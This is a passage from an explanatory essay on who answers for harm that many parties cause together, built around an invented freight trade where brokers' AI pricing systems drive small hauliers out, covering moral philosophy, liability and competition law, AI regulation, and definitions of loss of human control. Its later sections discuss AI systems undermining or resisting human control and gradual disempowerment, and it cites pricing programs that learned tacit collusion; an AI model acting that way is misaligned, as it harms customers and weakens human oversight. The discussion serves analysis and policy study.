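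On the brokers' own numbers, such a body could have left all ten firms better off. Suppose it had let six firms delegate and required four to keep season-long contracts. The six would each have ended at −1 and the four at −6. If each of the six had paid 2 into a common fund, the four could have received 3 each, and all ten would have ended at −3 instead of −5. The small hauliers would have survived, and customers could still have got quotes at midnight. A scheme like this might need the government's permission, because competitors would be agreeing on how to trade.

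In a later book, which Gendreau (2020) reviews in *Group Duties*, Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. Only collectives have both shared goals and a shared procedure for deciding, and only they can have duties of their own. Members of a coalition share a goal but have no such procedure, and Collins thinks each should do her part, presuming that the others will do theirs. In a combination, each person should do the best she can given what she expects the others to do.

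A director who expects all nine rivals to delegate can do little for the small hauliers by refusing, so as a member of a combination she may have no duty to refuse. If the ten brokers had publicly adopted the aim of keeping season-long contracts, she would have had a duty to keep hers without waiting for proof that the others were doing the same. A firm that wants to stay free to delegate therefore has a reason to avoid signing even a vague declaration.

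A duty to organise may seem to require nothing if the others refuse. Hormio cites Alexander Dietz's argument that when a group ought to do something, a member has a corresponding reason to do her part only if others are doing theirs. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, asks people to signal their willingness to coordinate, which a director can do however her rivals respond.

Signalling may be too easy, since a director could write one letter and consider her duty done. But the letter may achieve something even if it fails. Once she has asked nine rivals for a common rule and they have all said no, each has individually refused on a known date, where before it had only bought some software, and the haulier can ask about that refusal.

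*Group duties without decision-making procedures* disputes Collins's claim that a group needs a procedure before it can have a duty. Björnsson offers an alternative in *On individual and shared obligations*. He holds that a person has an obligation to do something if it matters morally and if caring as much as others can fairly demand would ensure that she did it. He extends the idea to unorganised groups, whose members can all care or fail to care. On this view, if at least four brokers would have kept season-long contracts had all ten directors cared enough about the hauliers, the ten shared an obligation that none of them had alone. It is hard to say, though, how much caring we can fairly demand of someone whose firm may go out of business.

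### Governments

A government could have done more than anyone else, because one rule on contract lengths would bind all ten brokers. It may have known nothing in the first year, but a minister can hardly claim not to know after hauliers have been writing to their representatives for months. Ministers also have to answer questions in public, and the state can pay compensation.

However, a regulator may have reasons not to look. Thompson describes the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It had to both promote drilling and keep it safe, and it granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. Its senior officials received perks from the industry and later took jobs there. Thompson thinks the two tasks would have conflicted even without the corruption. The government later split the agency into three. A transport ministry that wants fast, cheap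 freight would have a similar conflict over a rule that made freight slower or more expensive.

When a state makes amends, its citizens pay. Hormio describes a disagreement over whether this is fair. Avia Pasternak thinks citizens of democracies take part in what their states do and should accept a share of the cost. Holly Lawford-Smith thinks ordinary citizens are almost never to blame for their state's policies, since the state consists of the government and its employees. The haulier pays taxes too, so she would fund a small part of her own compensation.

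Lawford-Smith and a co-author also argue that a state has a stronger duty to deal with a harm it helped to cause than with one it can merely reduce. The government in the freight story would have this stronger duty if its departments had always given their loads to whichever broker sent the cheapest overnight quote.

Governments also compete with each other. If a strict rule sends brokers across the border, ministers can claim, as the directors did, that they had no choice, and nobody has authority over the two governments as they have over the brokers.

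### Everyone who takes part

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a different approach, the "social connection model". Under this model, people share responsibility for an unjust social structure because their everyday actions help to produce it, whether or not they did anything wrong. Young focused more on what people should do next than on the past, and argued that they can meet this responsibility only by acting together to change the structure.

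Young judged how much to expect of each person by their power, privilege, interest and ability to act collectively. The banks have a lot of power over the hauliers, because their lending habits set the threshold of four brokers. If they had lent against a haulier's record of work instead of the length of her contracts, she might still be in business. Customers have privilege in that they benefit from quick quotes. The hauliers have the strongest interest in change, and Young expected the victims of a structure to help change it. The hauliers could also act collectively, for instance by refusing to work without notice.

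A responsibility that everyone shares can leave people unsure what to do. Hormio mentions two attempts to make it more specific. Robin Zheng ties it to social roles, so a loan officer would try to change the bank's lending rules, and a customer's purchasing manager would ask brokers about notice periods. Anne Schwenkenbecher holds that individuals can share an obligation to contribute to large collective efforts if a campaign exists and they think others probably intend to join. Starting a campaign can therefore give other people new obligations.

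Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that if we only ever look forward, people with a responsibility to change a structure can fail to act year after year, and we will still only tell them what to do next. She thought that those who fail to do their part become blameworthy once the time for acting has passed.

Young avoided blame because she thought that it makes people defensive when the aim is to get them to work together, and that blaming a few people suggests the rest have nothing to do. The co-chair of the 11 September commission had a similar fear about naming culprits. But Young did not want to abolish blame for identifiable wrongs, and her view needs little change to include Nussbaum's point. A lender who heard about the closures in the second year and had done nothing by the fourth is to blame for those two years of inaction, but not, for that reason, for the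 closures that had already happened.

### No one

The haulier may be told that nobody is answerable. List gives an example in which this seems right. An unusual flow of pedestrians leads to a stampede in a town centre and people get hurt, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behave properly. He sees no responsibility to assign, and the pedestrians are far too loose a group to bear any.

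The first months of the freight story resemble the stampede, since ten firms made sensible purchases whose combined effect nobody expected. The later period differs because the brokers, banks and ministers had months or years to respond to the closures, while a stampede is over before anyone can respond.

Holding everyone answerable can also mean, in practice, that no one is. Thompson quotes the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who said of bureaucratic inefficiency that "we all have a hand in it", and comments that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to do anything.

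Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for dealing with it. Nobody is to blame for an ordinary flood, but governments often help the victims, and somebody is in charge of the flood defences. If the engineer in charge lets a wall crumble and the river floods again, people know who should answer for it.

### Naming someone in advance

Thompson proposes something similar for organisations, which he calls design responsibility and which concerns the structure behind an outcome. People who knew a structure was defective, had the power to change it and left it alone can be responsible even for a very large harm. But searching for past designers raises the problem of many hands again. Some have left, some knew about the defect but could not fix it, and others could have fixed it but did not know.

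He therefore looks to the future. After a disaster, investigators should separate structural faults from individual mistakes. Then somebody should appoint particular people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job and another disaster follows, we will know whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster itself.

Overseers need to be independent and well informed. Thompson links these requirements to the usual excuses, since an independent overseer cannot claim that someone coerced her and a well-informed one cannot claim ignorance. Unlike the ten directors, an overseer who met both requirements would have had neither excuse even before anything went wrong.

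The two requirements conflict, because people learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it, where they also make friends. A retired broker would know where to look for problems but might be slow to report an old colleague. A civil servant with no friends in the trade might need a year to understand how a profit margin affects renewals.

Thompson would partly make up for this by adding a body with a different outlook. Alaska got a citizens' advisory council after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the commission on the Gulf of Mexico spill recommended one too. A council of hauliers could do the same job in the freight trade. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands, but their only task would be oversight.

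Somebody must then oversee the overseers, and so on without end. Thompson prefers bodies of equal rank with different tasks, and rules for settling conflicts between them. Where one body must stand above another, he thinks it should do a different job. His example is a plan for the agencies that rate the risk of securities, which the US Senate adopted in 2010 but Congress dropped from the final law. An independent board would have chosen the agency to rate each new security of a certain kind, but would not have checked the ratings itself. The bank selling the security would have paid the agency whatever the rating.

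### Overseers for a market and for rival states

The rating plan suggests how oversight of a whole market might work. A freight board could assign an auditor to each broker's pricing system, at the broker's expense, and collect figures that the brokers keep secret from one another. It would need to notice when the number of brokers offering season-long contracts fell from six to five, and warn the minister before it fell below four, but it would not need to run the trade or judge individual prices. The brokers' own trade association would know more about freight, but it depends on its members' fees. A government would probably have to set up the board, because brokers might well refuse their auditors if they could.

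Critics can object that naming overseers produces scapegoats. When the hauliers close, everybody will blame the board, and the ten directors may take less care because they expect the board to catch any problem. An overseer without enough authority also takes the blame for things he can't change, like the clerk who has to approve 2,000 decisions a day. The 11 September commission's main proposal led to such a position, the new post of National Intelligence Director. Thompson notes that the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

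The haulier's three questions help to distinguish a fair appointment from the appointment of a scapegoat. The board should answer for what it did with the figures, such as whether it gave a warning in time, but only if it could see them and act on them. The directors would still answer for their own contracts. This doesn't remove the objection entirely, because an angry public may ignore such distinctions, and good candidates may turn the job down for that reason.

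Rival states have no government above them to appoint anyone. Hormio reports Toni Erskine's proposal that states should form an informal "coalition of the obligated" on climate change, because existing international organisations have not responded effectively or are unfit to do so. A coalition can begin without every state, which suits climate change because each cut in emissions helps. It suits an arms race less well, because a state that fears being overtaken by one particular rival gains little reassurance from its allies' restraint.

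The International Atomic Energy Agency is a more useful model for that situation. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can report a state to the United Nations Security Council. The inspectors are fairly independent and know their subject. Yet North Korea expelled them in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Overseers of this kind can answer for whether they looked and what they reported, but not for failing to prevent a violation, because states have not given them the power to do so. Their reports would still help states that would hold back if they were sure their rivals were doing the same.

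The table applies to the closures across the trade. A broker that broke a contract with one haulier has a simpler case to answer.

| Candidate | Blame | Duty to repair | Duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and managers | Some, if they ignored warnings or never asked for a common rule | Mainly an explanation and an apology | Limits on their own system, and pressure for a common rule |
| Engineers | Some, if they knew of a danger and left it | Mainly an explanation | Safer settings |
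| Each broker as a firm | Stronger for firms that delegated after the closures began | A share of the cost | Its own contracts, and support for a body that can bind all ten |
| AI suppliers | Depends on what they could see across their customers | A contribution, if profiting from the change is enough | Strongest where customers cannot easily switch |
| The ten brokers together | Doubtful, and falls on those who refused to organise | Possible only through a common fund | Each has a duty to help to organise |
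| Governments | Some, once they knew and did nothing | Compensation from taxes | Strongest, since one rule can bind everyone |
| Everyone who takes part | None for taking part, some for years of inaction | Small, through prices or taxes | Shared according to power, benefit and interest |
| Named overseers | None for past closures, but full blame for neglecting their task | None | Strong, if they have the information and power |
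| No one | Plausible for the first months | Leaves victims to charity or public relief | Implausible, since several parties could act |

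## How does the law treat harm that many parties cause together?

If the owner of the three-lorry firm sues the ten brokers, she will normally have to prove that a defendant wronged her and that she would still have her business if it had not. All ten brokers delegated, and seven were enough to make the banks stop lending, so each can reply that she would have lost her business even if it had not delegated. Judges often reject that reply, but they are much less willing to drop the requirement that the defendant did something wrong.

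### When every defendant points to the others

In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had merged with another before burning a man's property. The railway had to pay if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many US courts, gives an example closer to the freight trade. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a drop, and it goes over. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so no one person was needed. The institute counts all three as causes, and the NESS test likewise implies that all ten brokers are causes.

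Courts often impose joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause harm that can't be divided between them. The victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, who can then usually seek contributions from the others. In 1952 the Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule to two companies whose pipes had separately leaked salt water into a man's lake and killed his fish. If the hauliers' losses came to 4 million and six of the ten brokers had gone bankrupt, the other four would each end up paying 1 million instead of 400,000. The rule makes the solvent wrongdoers, rather than the victim, bear the risk that the others can't pay.

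In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court extended the rule to a case where only one defendant had caused the harm. Two hunters carelessly shot towards the same man, a shot hit his eye, and nobody could tell whose it was. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he hadn't caused it.

But the hunters had fired carelessly, and the companies had let their pipes leak. The brokers could admit that they all caused the closures and still win, because competing for customers is not in itself a wrong. In 1892 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim by a shipping company whose rivals had jointly undercut it to drive it out of the China tea trade, because they had used no unlawful means and were protecting their own business. Modern competition law might well prohibit that alliance, but it would not prohibit one shipowner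 from undercutting another. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes someone financial loss without injuring them or damaging their property.

### *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*

Market-share liability goes further than joint liability in one respect, because it can make a company pay even when the company probably did not harm the person suing.

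Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. According to Judith Sindell's complaint, the drug did not work, and the companies knew or should have known that it could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear. Sindell had a malignant bladder tumour removed and needed constant monitoring afterwards. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists used whichever brand they had in stock, so nobody could tell which company had made the pills her mother took.

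In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California would not apply the rule about the hunters unchanged, because both hunters had been in court, while the company that harmed Sindell might not have been among the five before the judges. The court held that if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken, each would have to pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by proving that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

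Over many cases, a company's payments roughly match the harm it caused. Suppose 1,000 women each lost $1 million and a company sold 10% of the DES. Its pills probably harmed about 100 of the women, who lost about $100 million in total. If all 1,000 sue and the company pays a tenth of each woman's loss, it pays $100 million.

Three of the seven judges dissented. They objected that a company might have to pay even though it very likely played no part in the plaintiff's injury, and that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that 10% of the market was not enough. Three years later it made clear that each maker owes only its own share, so a woman who can't find all the makers bears the missing shares herself. Courts in several other states have refused to adopt the rule.

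### What a claim against the ten brokers would need

Sindell's lawyers also argued two other theories, which the court rejected. One was "concert of action", which makes people liable for a wrong they planned together or knowingly helped one another commit. The other was industry-wide liability, which came from a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps.

| Device | Wrong that the haulier would have to prove | What each broker would pay |
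|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Each broker wronged her | Up to the whole loss |
| Market-share liability | Each broker sold the same harmful product or service | Its share of the market |
| Concert of action | The brokers had a common plan to do wrong, or knowingly helped one another do it | Up to the whole loss |
| Industry-wide liability | The brokers jointly controlled a danger and handled it carelessly | Up to the whole loss |

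The wrong is the hardest part to establish. The DES makers had relied on one another's tests and promotion, but the court considered this common industry practice, not evidence of a common plan. The brokers copied one another in the same way. The judge in the blasting-cap case thought that joint liability might be reasonable for an industry of five or ten producers, a size that would fit the brokers, but those manufacturers had left some of their safety work to a trade association. Brokers that never organised would therefore escape joint liability, while brokers with a joint committee on the treatment of hauliers might not. This would discourage brokers from organising, which is a problem if, as Collins argues, they had a duty to do so.

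The haulier would also have to show that the change in the trade harmed her. Small hauliers closed before there was any AI, because an owner retired or a lorry broke down. She knows who the brokers are, but may find it hard to prove that short contracts, and not her own mistakes, ended her business. Sindell had the opposite problem, because she knew which drug had made her ill but not which company had produced it.

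The brokers' shares are easier to measure, since a court could count the loads each one handled. But these shares may not match what each broker contributed to the harm. Companies that sold twice as much DES harmed about twice as many women, whereas the first six delegations alone would not have put any hauliers out of business. The banks also contributed, though they handled no loads.

A legislature could make such conduct a legal wrong. If the law required every broker to offer a third of its work on season-long contracts, each broker that ignored the requirement would have broken a duty, and the rules on joint liability could then apply.

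### Competition law and the shared tool

Competition law is the nearest fit because it already deals with the combined effects of rival firms' conduct. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but rivals who behave alike without agreeing do not break it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court threw out a claim that regional telephone companies had agreed to keep out of one another's territories, since each had its own reasons not to enter the others' markets. The brokers would have an even stronger defense. In the first version of their game, each broker does better by delegating whatever the other nine do, so nobody could infer an agreement from the fact that all ten delegated.

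Pricing systems make this gap in the law more important. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms normally would and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, though nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. If real systems did this, customers would pay a cartel's prices even though no one had agreed to fix them.

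Lawyers have had more success where rivals use the same system and put their private data into it. In 1939 the US Supreme Court decided a case in which a cinema operator had written to eight film distributors demanding a minimum ticket price. Each letter listed all eight recipients, so every distributor knew the others had received the same demand, and the court treated their compliance as an agreement.

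Tenants made a similar argument about RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. Starting in late 2022, they sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential figures on rents and vacancies, knowing that their competitors did too, and then followed its recommendations. The judge let the main claims go ahead in 2023.

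On 15 October 2026 he approved settlements under which 41 landlords and managers will pay $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that payments to tenants will depend on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, and that about $222 million will be left after lawyers' fees and expenses. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether they broke the law. The litigation against RealPage and the remaining defendants continues, contrary to the headline on Strupp's article.

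Under US law, companies that fix prices together are jointly and severally liable for three times the damage, and one that pays can't recover anything from the others. The settling landlords' payments are deducted from the total, but each remaining defendant can be held liable for the rest. Each defendant therefore does better to settle before the others, which gives victims leverage that Sindell's lawyers did not have.

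Public authorities have also brought cases. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and in November 2025 proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. The department later settled with Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). In September 2026 the District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Monterose, 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

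States have also changed their laws. Since December 2025, New York has forbidden landlords to set rents with software that uses data from several landlords to coordinate rents. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which is one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressure others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a claim, because a plaintiff need not rule out at the outset that the firms acted independently.

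A price recommendation is not unlawful just because software made it, as Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* points out. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim by guests of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. The guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

These cases would not apply to the ten brokers, because they bought ten separate systems. If several had used one supplier that pooled what each paid its hauliers, they might have faced a case like RealPage's, since it is illegal for buyers to fix what they pay, just as it is for sellers to fix what they charge. A court would then order them to stop sharing data, but their systems could go on repricing against one another using public prices, and contracts would still last only days. Competition law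 exists to stop firms competing too little, so it does not address the harm to hauliers that closed because brokers competed hard.

### Whether rivals may agree to hold back

Competition law might even prevent a remedy, such as the scheme in which six brokers would pay the other four to keep season-long contracts. A lawyer would probably advise the brokers not to sign it without official permission.

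In the 1970s an American society of engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, and defended the ban by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress had made competition the rule, so the engineers could not justify a ban by arguing that competition was bad for the public. An agreement among AI developers to delay more capable models would face the same objection, since it would limit what customers can buy.

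In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, but firms that want to hold back technology for better reasons also have cause for caution. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emission limits in a deal with California. It dropped the inquiry a few months later without bringing a case.

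Competition law is a smaller obstacle than these cases may suggest. EU law exempts agreements that bring benefits if consumers receive a fair share of them and the restrictions are necessary. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule that would bind them all. A developer can announce its own safeguards without asking anyone, as Anthropic did when it committed to hosting outside evaluators. Agreeing on a pace of development is riskier than agreeing on a testing standard, because it directly restricts output. A company that blames competition law for its failure to slow down should therefore be able to show that it asked for an exemption or a statute.

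### States and climate change

Rival states have no legislature above them, but they have existing duties, and a court can explain what those duties require. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion isn't binding, but it carries considerable legal, political and moral weight, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*.

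Some states had argued that nobody could be held responsible for a harm to which so many contribute. In the text published by the United Nations, the judges accepted that the danger comes from "the sum of all activities" that emit greenhouse gases, not from any particular one. They concluded that because of this combined effect, each state must take care to prevent the danger, even where an activity under its control is insignificant in isolation.

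On this view, a state does wrong by failing to take proper care, for instance by not limiting what companies emit, rather than by emitting. This is wrong even if no one proves that the state caused any damage. Causation matters only when another state asks for compensation, so a state can't escape responsibility by showing that the climate would have warmed without it.

The judges held that a claimant seeking compensation must show, in each case, a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the failure and its own loss. They rejected the arguments that such a link is impossible to prove and that courts should presume it. Other causes do not by themselves free a state from having to pay. An injured state may also sue one responsible state without suing the rest. Even a state that has suffered no injury may demand that another stop its breach, though it can't claim compensation for itself.

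This reasoning would be hard to extend to a race between states to hand decisions to AI. The court was applying a duty not to damage other countries' environments, which goes back to a 1941 arbitration between the United States and Canada over smelter fumes. There is no comparable history of rulings on competitive delegation. The judges could also rely on records of each state's past and present emissions, but there is no unit for measuring how much decision-making a country has handed to AI. If states set a similar duty for delegation by treaty, however, the opinion gives them a model for enforcing it against one state at a time.

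### What AI law covers

The law on AI products is changing fastest in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the cut-off by one day, so some summaries still give the old date. Member states must write the directive into national law, and their progress has been uneven. Germany was well ahead of Spain in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had still not published a draft of its law days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

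The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and if two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. A company that pays can then seek a share from the others. Where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, judges must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely, though the company may still rebut the presumption. This removes much of the difficulty people face when the system that harmed them cannot be explained.

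The directive does not cover the haulier's lost business. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private data or to property that they do not use exclusively for work. Its definition of a defect comes closest to the brokers' situation, because it takes into account the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with the one in question. However, rival pricing systems affect one another without being used together.

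The European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that Europe needed less regulation (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Italy has meanwhile adopted its own rules, in force since 30 September, which include a rebuttable presumption of causation and a right to sue the liability insurer directly (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*). A directive revived on the 2022 model would still require the haulier to show that some broker was at fault.

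The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm and divides duties along the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it takes over the provider's duties. These rules will apply from December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

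The list doesn't include freight pricing. It does include decisions to end "work-related contractual relationships", so a system that dropped self-employed drivers might count as high-risk, though one that dropped haulage companies probably would not. Even if a system did count as high-risk, its provider and deployer would answer only for that system, so ten brokers could together cause the same closures even if they all complied.

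One part of the Act does address effects on society as a whole. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on society that can spread through the supply chain. If two or three developers supplied the models behind all ten brokers, this duty could in principle lead one of them to study how its customers were affecting a trade. But the duty concerns the risks of that developer's own model, and the code of practice that guides companies on it singles out weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, none of which covers the shortening of contracts.

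California, New York and Illinois have each legislated on the developers of the most capable models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It ties catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and also requires published safety plans and incident reports. No developer would have to report forty closures spread over two years, or a much larger loss of livelihoods that came about gradually across an economy.

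The voluntary White House accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, but it gives no signatory a duty concerning what the six companies do together. An auditor could find no fault with any one of them even if competition between the companies caused the harm the signatories feared.

### Rules that start from the combined result

Some older laws let regulators impose duties on every firm in a trade without finding any of them at fault. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if features of it harm competition, even if no company has broken the law. After one such investigation, it required the largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms. It could not use this power to save season-long contracts that hauliers needed unless it found harm to competition.

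Stock exchanges have an even simpler rule. If the S&P 500 index of US shares falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading across the American market normally stops for 15 minutes. It can stop again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The rule binds every exchange, so traders can't avoid it by moving their orders. In the flash crash, only New York slowed trading, and traders took their orders elsewhere. The rule halted the market four times in March 2020, without anyone first having to work out whose selling had caused the fall.

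## Is an outcome without an author a loss of human control?

A stock exchange can stop a crash that nobody chose, so a result can lack an author and still be under somebody's control. Whether the freight trade is out of control is harder to say, because people who speak of losing "human control" may have any of four things in mind:

- Control of one's own acts: a person decides what she does, for reasons that she could accept or reject.
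- Collective control: an organised body, such as a board or a parliament, aims at a result and brings it about.
- Influence: people affect a result through their work, their purchases and their votes, although none of them decides it.
- The power to reverse: somebody could stop or undo the result, whether or not anybody chose it.

AI has affected each of these differently in the freight trade. A director still decides what her firm does, though she understands her system's decisions less well than she understood her clerks'. AI did not take away collective control of the trade, because nobody had it when brokers worked by telephone. Clerks and small hauliers used to influence how the trade treated people, and many of them have gone. The power to reverse remains for now, since a government rule, or four brokers acting together, could bring back season-long contracts for the hauliers who are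 left.

If an outcome has no author, that shows only that nobody exercised collective control over it. Anyone who calls the brokers' outcome a loss of control must therefore mean that one of the other three kinds of control was lost.

### What official definitions count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The brokers' pricing systems don't fit this description, because none of them hides what it does or resists being switched off.

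According to a footnote, this part of the review covers only "active" loss of control. The footnote distinguishes this from "passive" loss, in which widespread adoption undermines human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. So the review counts drift through adoption as a loss of control, but it covers similar scenarios only in part, under risks to human autonomy.

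Other official texts define loss of control differently. The European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose models describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Each director can do all three to her own system, so the brokers have not lost control under this definition, however short their contracts become. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is broader. It includes both gradual changes through which AI systems gain influence over the economy, culture and government, and people's deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems. Someone chooses such a release, so on this view a loss of control can have an author.

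Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions of loss of control and found no agreement. For example, the EU's code doesn't require the loss to be permanent, whereas the 2025 edition of the safety report required that there be no clear way to regain control. They propose grading events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Neither scale depends on whether anybody chose the event.

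The paper leaves out gradual disempowerment as too uncertain. That makes sense, since it is meant to help governments prepare for emergencies, and planners need an event to prepare for. But drift is then missing from its scale, as it is from much of the safety report, because of scope and not because anyone has shown that it isn't a loss of control.

### Influence that depended on being needed

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case that drift is a loss of control. They argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Their argument depends on how much the economy and the state now need people. Pay for work has been around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so firms have to pay people and sell to them. States need taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials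 can apply a harsh rule gently, and even a dictator has to find people to staff the security forces.

They cite countries that live on oil revenue as a precedent. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and one that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one, perhaps because its citizens already had institutions that could hold the government to account.

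In the freight trade, this influence took small forms. A clerk kept a haulier on through a bad month because he knew she was reliable. Drivers turned down a load that paid too little, and the broker had to raise its offer. None of them was trying to set contract lengths across the trade, but a broker that treated hauliers badly soon had trouble finding any. This kind of influence is control only in a weak sense, because it rules out some results without selecting one. But once it is gone, the trade can settle into arrangements that the clerks and drivers would have made unworkable.

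Losing this influence is a loss of human control, though it may sometimes be worth accepting. The clerk who protected one haulier may have shut out another because he disliked her accent, and soldiers who can refuse an order can also mount a coup. A machine that treats all hauliers alike might be fairer.

A loss of control could also be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer through dividends or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy does. Income and growth figures would not reveal this. The researchers suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how hard laws have become for people to understand.

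No one has shown that any such measure has passed a dangerous threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the possibility that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider effects on society as "highly speculative", and notes that researchers lack methods for detecting such effects. The freight trade example is invented, so it can illustrate how the loss would work but not how likely it is.

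### The control gap, and why a market cannot have one

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define missing control more exactly. They say an agent has a control gap when its causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". A pricing system can't respond to moral reasons, so it lacks moral control, but its makers can build it to behave as though it had some, for example by making it give every haulier notice.

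They judge how much control is enough by the risk to other people. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to a risk they shouldn't have to bear. A careful, sober driver who is dazzled by the sun may cause an equally bad accident without having a control gap. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, since we forgive some human failings that nobody needs to build into software. A gap can also exist before it does any harm. A broker whose system could drop every small haulier overnight has a control gap even if the system never does so, and the people behind the system already have a duty to close it.

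Only an agent can have a control gap. A market has no aims and makes no decisions, so there is no level of moral control it ought to have. Looking for the gap inside each broker doesn't help much either, because contracts could still run for days even if all ten brokers had flawless systems.

The government is a better candidate for having lost control, since it is an agent. Suppose ministers ought to be able to notice forty closures and respond, but have no figures on contract lengths and no legal power to set them. They then have less control over the trade than they should. Calling this a control gap stretches the definition, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks tie control gaps to the risks that an agent itself creates, and the ministry isn't dropping the hauliers.

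Their remedies are easier to apply to the trade. They describe four ways to close a gap:

1. Make sure that the artificial agent is a moral agent.
2. Give people meaningful control over it, so that they understand how it works and can intervene.
3. Add safety barriers, such as a hard limit on what it may do.
4. Change the circumstances in which it operates, through regulation or rules that an industry adopts for itself.

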